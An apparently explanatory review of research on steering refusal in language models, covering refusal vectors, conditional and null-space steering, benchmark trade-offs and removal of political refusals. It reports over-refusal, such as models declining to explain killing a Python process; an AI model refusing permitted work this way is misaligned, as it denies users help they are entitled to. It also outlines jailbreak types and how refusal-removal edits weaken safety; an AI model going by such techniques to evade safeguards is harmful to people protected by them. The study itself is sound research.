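Counting directions shows how an edit can produce refusal, but not what happens in the model after the edit. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effect of refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a network of connections from the output of one part to the input of another.

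They ran the model on the same text with and without steering and looked at the positions where its preferred next token changed. For each connection, they estimated how much of that change it carried:

importance ≈ (steered signal − unsteered signal) · average gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the choice of token responds to a small change in the signal. The researchers averaged it over ten steps between no steering and full steering, because the response can vary with the strength of steering. Then they kept the most important connections at their steered values and reset the rest to their unsteered values.

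About 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing on their own. These percentages count only connections from the steered layer onwards, because steering cannot change earlier ones.

Cheng and colleagues also blocked the vector's effect on one part of the network at a time. For each earlier token, an attention head computes a score, which sets how much the head takes from that token, and a value, which is the content it takes. The table shows how much less often steering succeeded when each part was blocked, averaged across the three models and across steering towards and away from refusal.

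| Blocked effect | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| On attention scores | 8.8 percentage points |
| On attention values, including indirect effects | 64.0 |
| On attention values, direct effect only | 47.0 |
| On MLPs, direct effect only | 45.2 |

Steering therefore works mainly by changing what the attention heads pass on and what the MLPs receive. It hardly depends on changing which tokens the heads attend to, although blocking the attention scores still reduced its effect by up to 15 points in Llama.

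A little algebra shows why the scores matter so little. A head's output is the sum of the values vⱼ, weighted by the scores aⱼ. Steering adds the same vector s to every token, so each value gains some multiple cⱼ of sW, where W is a fixed matrix belonging to that head. The output therefore gains:

(a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …) sW

The scores affect only the number in brackets, which sets the size of the gain. The gain always has the same direction as sW, regardless of which tokens the head attends to or what the prompt is about.

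The researchers identified which tokens these contributions make more likely. Some heads in Gemma promoted words of prohibition, such as "forbidding" and "never", while others promoted words about harm. One head made harm-related words less likely, partly undoing the effect. So a single refusal vector acts through many heads, which add different and sometimes conflicting content.

Even so, different vectors mostly used the same connections. Besides taking the difference in means, Cheng and colleagues trained refusal vectors for Gemma and Llama in two other ways. The vectors pointed in different directions, with similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of important connections overlapped by about 90% or more. The connections found for one vector also carried most of the effect of another, while a random set twice as large carried less than 10%.

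This is good evidence that quite different vectors can act through one pathway. But all of them targeted the same behaviour and were added at the same layer. Nobody has shown that the vectors for incomplete requests or questions about the model use this pathway too. The experiment also traced the effect of an added vector, and a model that refuses without one might use other connections.

### One control or several mechanisms?

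The evidence fits two explanations. One is that the model has a single mechanism for refusing. Harmful requests, gaps in the model's knowledge and missing files can all trigger it, and a vector that acts on it affects every kind of refusal. The other is that the model has several mechanisms for refusing, and a vector averaged over many prompts happens to affect them together.

The similar trade-offs, the shared connections and the success of one direction with harmful requests all support the idea of a single control. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) adds to this evidence. It found that a direction for a compliant persona, a character the model can adopt, reduced refusal even though its similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. The persona direction therefore can't work mainly by cancelling the refusal direction. It may instead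 change something earlier that feeds into refusal.

A single control explains other findings less well. Removing one direction often left other refusals in place, and the reasons a model gave depended on which vector was used. Son and colleagues combine the two readings. They propose that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and later layers then specify the grounds. In their models, the signal distinguishing "don't know" from safety refusals stayed near zero through most of the network and grew sharply in the final layers. They had defined that signal at the final layer, which could have produced the pattern by itself, but the pattern held when they used other layers as the reference.

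This account fits most of the results on harmful requests and missing knowledge. It explains why different vectors cause similar numbers of refusals with different wording. It fits refusal in general contexts less well, because ablating up to five directions should have removed a shared step if those directions included it.

The number of directions may also depend on training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traced the compact refusal direction in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to training examples that repeatedly began in the same way. Training on more varied openings could spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to remove. If larger models behave the same way, a single refusal direction is partly a product of repetitive training data.

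The two readings predict different side effects. If there is one control, any two vectors that raise refusals of harmful requests by the same amount should also cause the same over-refusal. Choosing better prompts for the vector would not help much, and only applying it more selectively would reduce the over-refusal. If there are several mechanisms, the side effects should depend on which ones a vector affects, and a well-chosen vector could raise safety refusals without making the model claim ignorance more often.

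So far, over-refusal seems to fit the first prediction better. Son and colleagues found that adding either the "don't know" or the safety direction generally raised refusals on harmless prompts of both types, strongly in Llama and only slightly in Gemma. The wording of responses seems to fit the second prediction better, because a vector can change how a model describes itself or explains its decision without changing the refusal rate. Counting refusals would miss this change.

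If refusal depends on several mechanisms, widening an edit to cover them all would also be risky. Qwen lost coherence when Wang and colleagues removed three or more directions, which suggests that the extra directions also supported ordinary writing. If refusal has a single shared control, weakening it to reduce over-refusal could also make the model less likely to decline questions it can't answer. Benchmarks such as MMLU would not detect this, because all their questions have answers. Testers would need to include questions that the model should decline, such as ones about people who don't exist, and count how often it invents a reply.

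## Can a model be made to refuse more without getting worse at harmless tasks?

The simplest way to make a model refuse more is to steer it the same way on every input. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this to Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. The steered model refused far more harmful requests, but it also refused many harmless ones and did much worse on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Most later methods try to avoid this damage by adjusting the steering to the input, so that harmless prompts receive little or none.

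### Raising a refusal feature on every input

O'Brien and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the activations after the model's sixth layer. To find features related to refusal, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active as it refused. Fifty-two were active on at least two tokens. They clamped each of these in turn to 12 and gave the model 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised as fiction or role play. Most features barely raised refusals of harmful requests, and many lowered them. But feature 22373 raised them from 58% to 97%, and feature 20528 to 84%.

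The main experiments used feature 22373 at two strengths. XSTest, in the table below, includes 250 harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions.

| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
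| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Going from 10 to 12 raised refusal of harmful requests by about 5 points, but lowered MMLU by 23 points and GSM8K by 34. At 12, the model also refused two-thirds of Wild Guard's harmless requests.

Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, take stronger steering to block than others. One kind adds a string of tokens, found by optimisation, that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure". Clamping both refusal features to 4 cut this attack's success rate from 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell by 3 points and GSM8K did not fall. In another kind, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it gets an answer. Clamping feature 22373 to 4 cut this attack's success rate from 91% to 87%.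 The rate fell to 10% only at a value of 12, which caused all the damage shown in the table.

Ability can also drop suddenly as steering gets stronger. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping one refusal feature to 1.5 raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 73%, and of harmless ones from 3% to 7%. MMLU fell by about 2 points and GSM8K did not fall. At 2.5, the model refused 80% of harmful requests, but its score on GSM8K's arithmetic problems had dropped from 79% to 61%. At 3, it refused 82% of harmful requests and its GSM8K score was only 7%, though it still scored 53% on MMLU.

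### Why did harmless tasks suffer?

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the model's benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including those without grim content, such as mathematics. The SAE itself did not cause the drop either. Passing the activations through it without clamping anything lowered MMLU by about 2 points and raised GSM8K by 3.

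The algebra of clamping suggests an explanation. The researchers added back whatever the SAE failed to rebuild, so the edit reduces to:

h′ = h + (c − z)d

Here c is the clamp value, z is the feature's value without clamping, and d is the feature's direction. On a harmful request, z may already be high, which makes the edit small, but on a history question z is close to zero and the edit is nearly cd. Clamping therefore makes the largest edits on the inputs least related to refusal, and it makes them at every token.

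Later layers then receive activations unlike those in training. Two findings fit this account. First, the steered model chose answer C on MMLU far more often than any other letter, as expected if a constant push favoured one answer whatever the question. Second, clamping a feature for Western philosophy could lower accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature did. With the philosophy feature raised, the model wrongly credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. So the damage probably comes from large constant edits in general and not from refusal in particular, although O'Brien and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism.

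They also tried multiplying the feature's natural value instead of setting it to a constant. At a factor of 500, refusals of XSTest's harmful prompts hardly changed, but refusals of its harmless prompts rose from 22% to 74%, and MMLU accuracy fell to 1.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers to most questions. Multiplying would have changed nothing if the feature's value were zero on harmless text, so the feature must be slightly active even on exam questions, and a large enough multiplier turns that small value into a large edit.

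### Steering only when the prompt seems harmful

If steering harmless inputs causes the damage, the obvious remedy is to leave them alone. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors. The first, v, is an ordinary refusal vector. The second, the condition vector c, serves only to decide whether to add the first:

h′ = h + g·αv, where g = 1 if the activation passes a test and 0 if it does not

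The test compares the activation with its projection onto c. Leaving out a small adjustment that the researchers make in practice, this similarity is:

s = |c·h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖)

If c = (1, 0) and the rule is to steer whenever the similarity s is above 0.5, then h = (3, 4) gives an s of 3/5, or 0.6, and the model receives the refusal vector. For h = (1, 4), s is about 0.24, so the model is not steered. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule is to steer if s at layer 7 is below 0.048. A request with a similarity of 0.03 would trigger refusal steering for the rest of the response, and one with 0.07 would not. Harmful requests have the lower similarity here, which works because the method only needs harmful and harmless requests to fall on different sides of the threshold. An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison.

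To build the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction from the Alpaca dataset. They tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
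| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without steering. Unconditionally adding the refusal vector raised refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts.

These results are good, but the test was easy. The harmless prompts also came from Alpaca and were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. Few resembled harmful requests or the other work that people give to language models. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) later tried conditional steering on three other models in *AlphaSteer*, and all three scored zero on both mathematics tests. Yet the same models answered between 76% and 94% of XSTest's harmless questions. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the check that triggers steering had misclassified mathematics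 as harmful. That is plausible, because a vector that separates crimes from everyday chat may not classify algebra as harmless. They were promoting a rival method, and a better threshold might have raised some of the scores. Still, a low refusal rate on ordinary prompts clearly does not guarantee that steering won't be triggered on other harmless tasks.

A separate classifier can decide which prompts to steer. O'Brien and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to flag harmful prompts and clamped feature 22373 to 12 only for those. Phi-3 Mini then refused 85.9% of Wild Guard's harmful requests and 9.1% of its harmless ones, and scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K. These results are far better than those from steering every prompt. However, the method requires a classifier nearly twice the size of the model it protects, and the classifier misses some harmful prompts. The comparison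 also favors the method, because the same group made Wild Guard and trained the classifier.

The remaining MMLU loss of 2.6 points is about 8% of the loss from constant steering, so the classifier may have flagged roughly 8% of the exam questions. The GSM8K score was 2 points higher than without steering. The unedited model presumably answered nearly all of those problems, so this difference is probably random variation.

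### Letting the strength vary with the input

Sheng and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with an edit that shrinks towards zero on harmless prompts. As a simplified example, suppose each activation has three numbers. Harmless prompts always produce activations with a third number of zero, like (3, 4, 0) or (1, 5, 0), while harmful prompts produce ones like (3, 4, 2). An edit proportional to the third number then has no effect on harmless prompts. If the edit adds half the third number times the refusal vector r, (3, 4, 0) stays the same and (3, 4, 2) becomes (3, 4, 2) + r.

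The third axis in this example is the null space of the harmless activations, meaning the directions in which they have no extent. To find it in a real model, the researchers collect activations from many harmless prompts and work out how far these extend in each direction. No direction is perfectly empty, so they keep the emptiest ones and treat the extent there as zero. They then fit a matrix Δ that works only through those directions and turns harmful activations into r as nearly as possible:

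h′ = h + λΔh, with Δh ≈ 0 for harmless prompts and Δh ≈ r for harmful ones

Because the target is the same vector r for every harmful prompt, the fitted matrix can only produce multiples of r, so the edit is equivalent to h′ = h + λ(w·h)r, where w is a single vector. This method is therefore closer to conditional steering than it looks, since both add one fixed refusal vector but set its strength differently.

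Sheng and colleagues tested it with seven kinds of jailbreak, each built on 100 harmful questions. Their other tests included XSTest and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH.

| Model | Steering | Attacks refused | XSTest answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 48% | 92.4% | 45% | 81% |
| | Always on | 100% | 4.0% | 37% | 65% |
| | Conditional | 81% | 90.0% | 0% | 0% |
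| | Null-space | 92% | 91.2% | 46% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 21% | 97.2% | 67% | 96% |
| | Always on | 100% | 71.6% | 2% | 1% |
| | Conditional | 67% | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | Null-space | 97% | 95.6% | 65% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 25% | 82.0% | 44% | 79% |
| | Always on | 99% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Conditional | 73% | 76.4% | 0% | 0% |
| | Null-space | 98% | 79.2% | 43% | 79% |

With the null-space edit, the models refused almost as many attacks as with constant steering and kept nearly all of their ability. The mathematics scores are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 problems per test, so changes of 1 to 3 points mean little. The small drops on XSTest are more believable because they occurred in all three models. Scores on a test of general instruction-following also fell modestly in each model, by 1.5 to 1.9 points.

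The rows for constant steering show why one test of ability is not enough. Llama refused nearly all the harmless XSTest questions but still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems. Qwen answered most of the XSTest questions but solved almost none of the GSM8K problems. Testing Llama only on arithmetic, or Qwen only on over-refusal, would have missed most of the harm.

There are reasons to doubt the null-space method. The edit is near zero only for prompts whose activations resemble the harmless sample, and near r only for those that resemble the harmful one, so disguising a harmful request may defeat it. Llama with the null-space edit refused only 63% of requests written in a cipher, compared with at least 92% for each of the other attacks, while constant steering stopped them all. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) also tried the method in *Constitutional Adapters* and found no consistent improvement over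 a plain refusal vector. Sheng and colleagues did not test coding or tool use.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, take a middle course. At each layer, they train a classifier to tell undesirable texts from neutral ones and use its probability as the steering strength. A token that the classifier rates at 0.02 receives 2% of the edit, and one rated at 0.95 receives nearly all of it. For edits that add a vector, the methods so far all have the form h′ = h + gαv, with a different g:

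| Method | Value of g |
|---|---|
| Constant steering | 1 |
| Conditional steering | 1 if the activation passes the test, otherwise 0 |
| Null-space steering | w·h |
| Dynamic scaling | 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) |

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report less toxic text and better-preserved performance than with conditional or null-space steering, but they were steering away from toxicity, not towards refusal. They also distinguish training texts that show the desired behaviour from texts that the edit should leave alone, which is more useful for refusal than their toxicity results. When the desired behaviour is refusal, the two sets have to differ, because the model should still answer harmless requests, such as a request for a recipe. The second set also needs to be broad. If it contains no mathematics or code, the method isn't trained to leave the model's behaviour on those tasks unchanged.

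### Training the model to tolerate the edit

Any detector will sometimes be wrong, so another approach is to make steering do less harm to the model's answers when it is applied by mistake. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, had reason to want this because the simple detectors they trained on the activations of Llama-2-chat-7B worked poorly in the earlier layers. They chose layer 20 because it was the first where the detector recognised ordinary prompts as safe clearly more often than chance (over 60% of the time). A detector not much better than that would steer a large share of harmless conversations.

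They therefore trained the model so that, on harmless prompts, its predictions with steering would match the original model's predictions without it. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

divergence = sum over tokens of p ln(p/q)

Here p is the probability the steered model gives a token, and q is the probability the original model gives it. If the original gives two words 50% each and the steered model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. If the two models agree, it is zero. In each round of training, the researchers picked a new steering vector for a concept such as crime or anger and gave it a random strength, which could be negative. They left some rounds unsteered so that the model would also keep working normally.

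The model did not learn to ignore steering on the harmful prompts where it is needed, though this training could in principle have taught it to. Stickland and colleagues attribute the result to the training prompts, which were ordinary questions. Jailbreaks look very different, so the tolerance did not carry over to them. If so, the method might protect less well against a harmful request phrased as an ordinary question.

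Their best version cut successful jailbreaks by 44%, from roughly 20% of hand-written attempts to about 11%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, fell by only 1.5%. Without the extra training, steering strongly enough to improve safety could lower the score by about a full point, which the researchers compare to the effect of halving the computation used to train the original model. Eighty conversations are too few to rule out smaller losses in any one skill. The method also changes the model's weights, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions of steering. But a single training run can be used with many vectors. A vector that made the model less inclined to agree with a user's wrong answer also worked well on the same trained model.

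### Constitutional adapters and the limits of knowledge tests

All these methods depend, at some stage, on examples of harmful requests or refusals. Lowet and Kurzeja also began that way, but found that what they had trained on known jailbreaks worked poorly on new ones. In September 2026 they described a method that trains on no harmful requests. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 documents in which an AI handles difficult situations in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. They produced a second set in the same way from a handbook on careful work that does not discuss values.

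They then trained a small add-on for each set and subtracted the second from the first, to cancel whatever the two sets shared, such as their style. The result is what they call a constitutional adapter. One version is a LoRA (low-rank adapter), a small change to the model's weights. The other edits activations:

h′ = h + α·max(0, w·h + b)·v

The strength of this edit also depends on the activation, and the edit adds nothing when w·h + b is negative. Training sets w, b and v together by having the model predict the text of the documents.

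The researchers tested the adapters mainly on Qwen3.5-4B. At the default strength, refusals of benign requests rose by an average of 10 to 18 percentage points, about as much as with a plain refusal vector. The increase varied a lot between training runs. Three copies of the activation adapter, trained with different random seeds but otherwise identical, raised refusals on XSTest by 11, 20 and 32 points.

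The next table gives changes in ability, in percentage points. The coding test has 1,140 tasks, and a task counts as solved only if the program passes every check. The tool-calling test has 3,981 items, including some where the right response is to call no function. Each figure is the average of three training runs, except those for the plain refusal vector.

| Edit | MMLU | GSM8K | Coding | Tool calling |
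|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered score | 73.8% | 96.2% | 45.8% | 78.3% |
| Plain refusal vector | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Activation edit, constitution only | −4.1 | −4.2 | −10.5 | −28.6 |
| Activation edit, handbook only | −4.7 | −1.7 | −8.4 | −33.4 |
| Activation edit, difference | −2.9 | −4.6 | −7.7 | −13.1 |
| LoRA, constitution only | −6.1 | −2.4 | −24.4 | −17.5 |
| LoRA, difference | −4.2 | −2.2 | −20.8 | −14.3 |

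Lowet and Kurzeja describe knowledge and mathematics as largely preserved. That is fair compared with the other two columns, but the MMLU losses are probably real, since they equal or exceed the margin of error of about 2.4 points. GSM8K is harder to judge because they used only 200 problems. The LoRA version of the adapter lowered the model's MMLU score by about 6% and its coding score by 45%, so it would have seemed nearly harmless to anyone who checked only MMLU.

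Part of the reason is that an MMLU answer needs only one letter, while a mistake at any token can break a 300-token program. If the risk of such a mistake were 0.1% per token, 74% of these programs would work, but only 41% would if steering raised the risk to 0.3%.

Length alone cannot explain the damage to tool calling, because the GSM8K answers also involved long reasoning and suffered little. Exact format may matter more. A model can recover from a clumsy sentence in the middle of a calculation, but a function call with a misplaced bracket fails. The handbook edit is consistent with this explanation. It had no safety content and made the model refuse less, but it damaged tool calling more than anything else in the table. Training on tens of millions of tokens of advice and fiction seems to have made the model worse at following the strict formats that tools require. Subtracting one edit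 from the other removed about half of that loss.

Refusals may also account for some of the coding loss. When the researchers trained LoRAs directly on the chat version of Qwen, the model often refused the programming tasks outright. It often complied when they used the LoRAs in the table, which were trained on the base version, before its training as an assistant.

Constant steering with the plain refusal vector barely reduced general ability in Lowet and Kurzeja's experiments, although constant steering had ruined Qwen2.5-7B's arithmetic in the null-space experiments. This is probably because they chose their vector and its strength with harmless prompts in mind. They rejected candidate vectors that noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts or failed other tests, which left 23 of 288. Then they set the strength so that refusals on XSTest rose by only about 10 points.

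But the vector also stopped fewer attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja ran two attacks that spread a harmful request over many turns of conversation, and these succeeded at least 95% of the time on the unsteered model. The refusal vector lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points on average, while the adapters lowered it by about 30, which still let roughly two in three attempts succeed.

A short safety instruction in the prompt also barely lowered scores on any of the four ability tests, and it worked about as well as steering against single-message attacks. But when the researchers put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the instruction and the attack, the model was less protected than with no instruction, while edits applied at every token kept working.

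The damage sometimes shows up on MMLU too. In Phi-3 Mini, clamping feature 20528 to 12 lowered the MMLU score by 11 points and the GSM8K score by only 6. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering the feature that wiped out arithmetic also lowered the MMLU score by 15 points. Which skill suffers first depends on the model and the edit, so a developer who wants a steered model to write code or operate tools has to test it on those tasks.

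## Can steering remove unwanted refusals and keep the warranted ones?

A programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program, but a model may mistake the question for a request for help with violence and refuse. Steering the model away from all refusal would prevent this over-refusal, but the model would then also help someone who asks how to kill a person.

### Why do models refuse harmless requests?

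*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs its 250 harmless questions with 200 harmful ones that differ from them by only a few words. Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. The researchers attribute this to over-sensitivity to certain words. If "kill" appeared mostly in requests that Meta trained the model to refuse, the word alone could come to trigger a refusal. The model sometimes refused even when it recognised the context. Asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, it mentioned video games but still refused. Removing Meta's standing instructions to the model, which stressed safety, reduced full refusals of the harmless questions from 38% to 14%.

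Newer models do much better on the older tests, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as close to saturated for the models it covers. But over-refusal persists in some fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of trials on harmless biology prompts, although there were only 12 prompts, each tried five times.

Some refusals also come from a filter outside the model, so steering the model cannot remove them. On the hard part of OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. In June 2026, even "What is protein?" set off the filter on Claude Fable 5, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

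### Separating the two kinds of refusal

In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) computed two directions for each model. The warranted-refusal direction is the usual difference in means between harmful and plainly harmless prompts. The unwanted-refusal direction replaces the harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful. The two directions overlap, so ablating either one from Llama 2 7B also removed refusals of the other kind.

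| Direction ablated | Harmful requests answered | Harmless OR-Bench requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| Warranted (v) | 93.0% | 100% |
| Unwanted (w) | 46.1% | 100% |
| Unwanted, minus the overlap | 3.1% | 65.6% |

To get the direction in the last row, they subtracted from w the part that lies along v. With v rescaled to length 1:

w′ = w − λ(v·w)v

If v = (1, 0) and w = (3, 4), then λ = 1 gives (0, 4), which is perpendicular to v. Ablating that direction doesn't change an activation's component along v, so this preserves the signal for warranted refusals. A smaller λ leaves some overlap with v and makes the model more permissive. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused at λ = 1, advised against it at 0.8 and gave instructions at 0.6.

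The method worked to some degree on all five models tested. The table shows scores before and after ablation with λ = 1. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the last column shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless OR-Bench requests answered | MMLU | ARC | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5% → 5% | 60.9% → 74.2% | 52.9% → 52.1% | 47.9% → 47.6% | 38.4 → 38.4 |
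| Llama 3 8B | 4% → 6% | 27.3% → 47.6% | 66.9% → 66.7% | 53.9% → 52.8% | 10.0 → 10.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3% → 5% | 14.8% → 65.6% | 47.6% → 47.2% | 44.9% → 44.8% | 11.6 → 11.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2% → 4% | 5.5% → 26.7% | 53.6% → 53.3% | 46.8% → 46.4% | 10.0 → 10.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5% → 5% | 4.7% → 30.5% | 63.8% → 63.4% | 53.7% → 53.5% | 6.9 → 6.9 |

The losses in ability are tiny, but both task tests are multiple choice, and the researchers did not test arithmetic or coding. The gains on OR-Bench may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers identified refusals by their stock opening phrases. For example, the fish response at λ = 0.8 opened with "I'm happy to help" and then gave no instructions, so this method would not count it as a refusal.

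Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, doubt that unwanted refusals share a single direction. They gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as translating a violent sentence or judging its sentiment. Warranted refusals had much the same direction whatever the task, while the direction for unwanted refusals changed from task to task. On average, the unwanted direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the warranted one. Ablating the warranted direction therefore leaves most of the unwanted one intact:

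remaining length = √(1 − 0.41²) ≈ 0.91

As expected, the ablation reduced warranted refusals more than unwanted ones. Steering that took the task into account removed all the unwanted refusals and preserved more of the warranted ones, but it requires knowing which task the user has set. But in Llama 2 7B, ablating the warranted direction removed nearly every refusal of both kinds. The overlap between the two kinds seems to depend on the model, the prompts or both.

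Another approach is to search for a vector that has different effects on different prompts. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, started with an ordinary refusal vector and adjusted it to minimise:

‖z(v) − z(refusal vector)‖² on harmful prompts + λ‖z(v) − z(no steering)‖² on harmless prompts

Here z is the activation at a later layer, and v has a fixed length. The adjusted vector should act like the refusal vector on harmful prompts and do nothing on harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector cut the share of harmful requests answered from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut the share of harmless requests answered in full from 56.3% to 38.4%. With the adjusted vector, the model fully answered 61.3% of harmless requests and answered 27.5% of harmful ones, so the adjusted vector kept only about a quarter of the original's safety gain. Both measures were 5 points better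 than with no steering, which is about the margin of error for 320 prompts.

Selective steering is also hard in models that take spoken requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that steering these models reduced over-refusal somewhat but could also reduce warranted refusals.

### Does safety hold under manipulation?

All these experiments measured safety on harmful requests in plain form. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, also tested steered models on prompts designed to get round their refusals. They used four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and compared five ways of finding a direction:

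- the difference in means
- the weights of a linear probe
- a vector trained to make the desired responses more likely
- ReFT-r1, which combines a probe with that kind of training
- the overlap-removing method of Wang, Hu and colleagues

Each direction comes from 256 examples, and the strength used is the one that best separated harmless from harmful requests. The table gives scores before and after steering with the overlap-removing method. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, and higher scores are safer.

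| Model | Harmless OR-Bench requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety, plain requests | Safety, manipulated requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 43% → 100% | 55% → 54% | 45% → 47% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 7B | 52% → 87% | 62% → 60% | 19% → 17% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3B | 64% → 92% | 49% → 51% | 31% → 35% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2B | 35% → 55% | 29% → 29% | 0% → 0% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

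Every method reduced over-refusal except the trained vector, which gave mixed results and made Llama 8B refuse more on OR-Bench. Safety on plainly harmful requests mostly held, though it fell by 10 points in Llama 8B with the probe and by 7 or 8 points in Llama 3B with three of the methods.

Steering against over-refusal reduced safety on manipulated requests in all 20 combinations of model and method. The drop was 19 to 30 points in Llama 8B, 5 to 18 in Qwen, 8 to 15 in Llama 3B and 10 to 16 in Gemma. Including refusals of harmful requests among the examples used to build the directions made little consistent difference. Without them, Goyal and Daumé found drops of 27 to 32 points in Llama 8B.

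General ability mostly held too. The only significant loss came from the trained vector in Qwen, whose MMLU score fell from 62% to 33%. But the arithmetic scores are weak evidence that ability was preserved. Gemma's score could not fall because it was zero even without steering, mostly because the model did not follow the required answer format. Qwen2.5-7B began at 19%, although the same model scored 96% on GSM8K in the null-space experiments. The arithmetic test therefore missed most of what Qwen could do, and may also have missed losses caused by steering.

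The safety result is more convincing because the drop was so consistent. Still, the 2,500 manipulated prompts were versions of only 100 harmful requests, so they provide less independent evidence than 2,500 separate requests would. Goyal and Daumé also edited only one layer at one token position, so they did not exactly repeat the method of Wang, Hu and colleagues, who ablated their direction at every layer and token. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) independently found that steering vectors learned entirely from harmless data also weakened safety in three other models.

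### Removing political refusals

Some refusals depend on a developer's or a government's policy. In *Refusal Steering* (December 2025), García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, all from the company Multiverse Computing, tried to remove political refusals from Chinese models while keeping refusals of harmful requests. Their main model was an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

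Without steering, the model refused 92.35% of 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics. A language model judged which answers were refusals, because many changed the subject or repeated the government's position without using a stock refusal phrase.

The researchers compared four ways of computing the direction. One was the plain difference in means. The weighted version gives more weight to prompts that the model refused or answered more clearly. The ridge version also allows for how much activations vary among prompts that the model answers:

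v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

Δ is the difference in means, Σ describes that variation, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose Δ = (4, 2), and the variances along the two axes are 4 and 1. Ignoring λ, the result is (1, 2), so the direction now points more along the second axis, where ordinary prompts differ less. The fourth version combines weighting with the ridge adjustment.

They computed each direction twice, once from narrow data and once from varied data. The narrow data contrasted 579 sensitive political questions with 562 ordinary questions about China. The varied data had 1,497 sensitive prompts and 3,712 others, including mathematics, code and conversation.

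| Method | Political refusals, narrow data | Harmful requests refused, narrow data | Political refusals, varied data | Harmful requests refused, varied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 33.2% | 81% | 58.8% | 92% |
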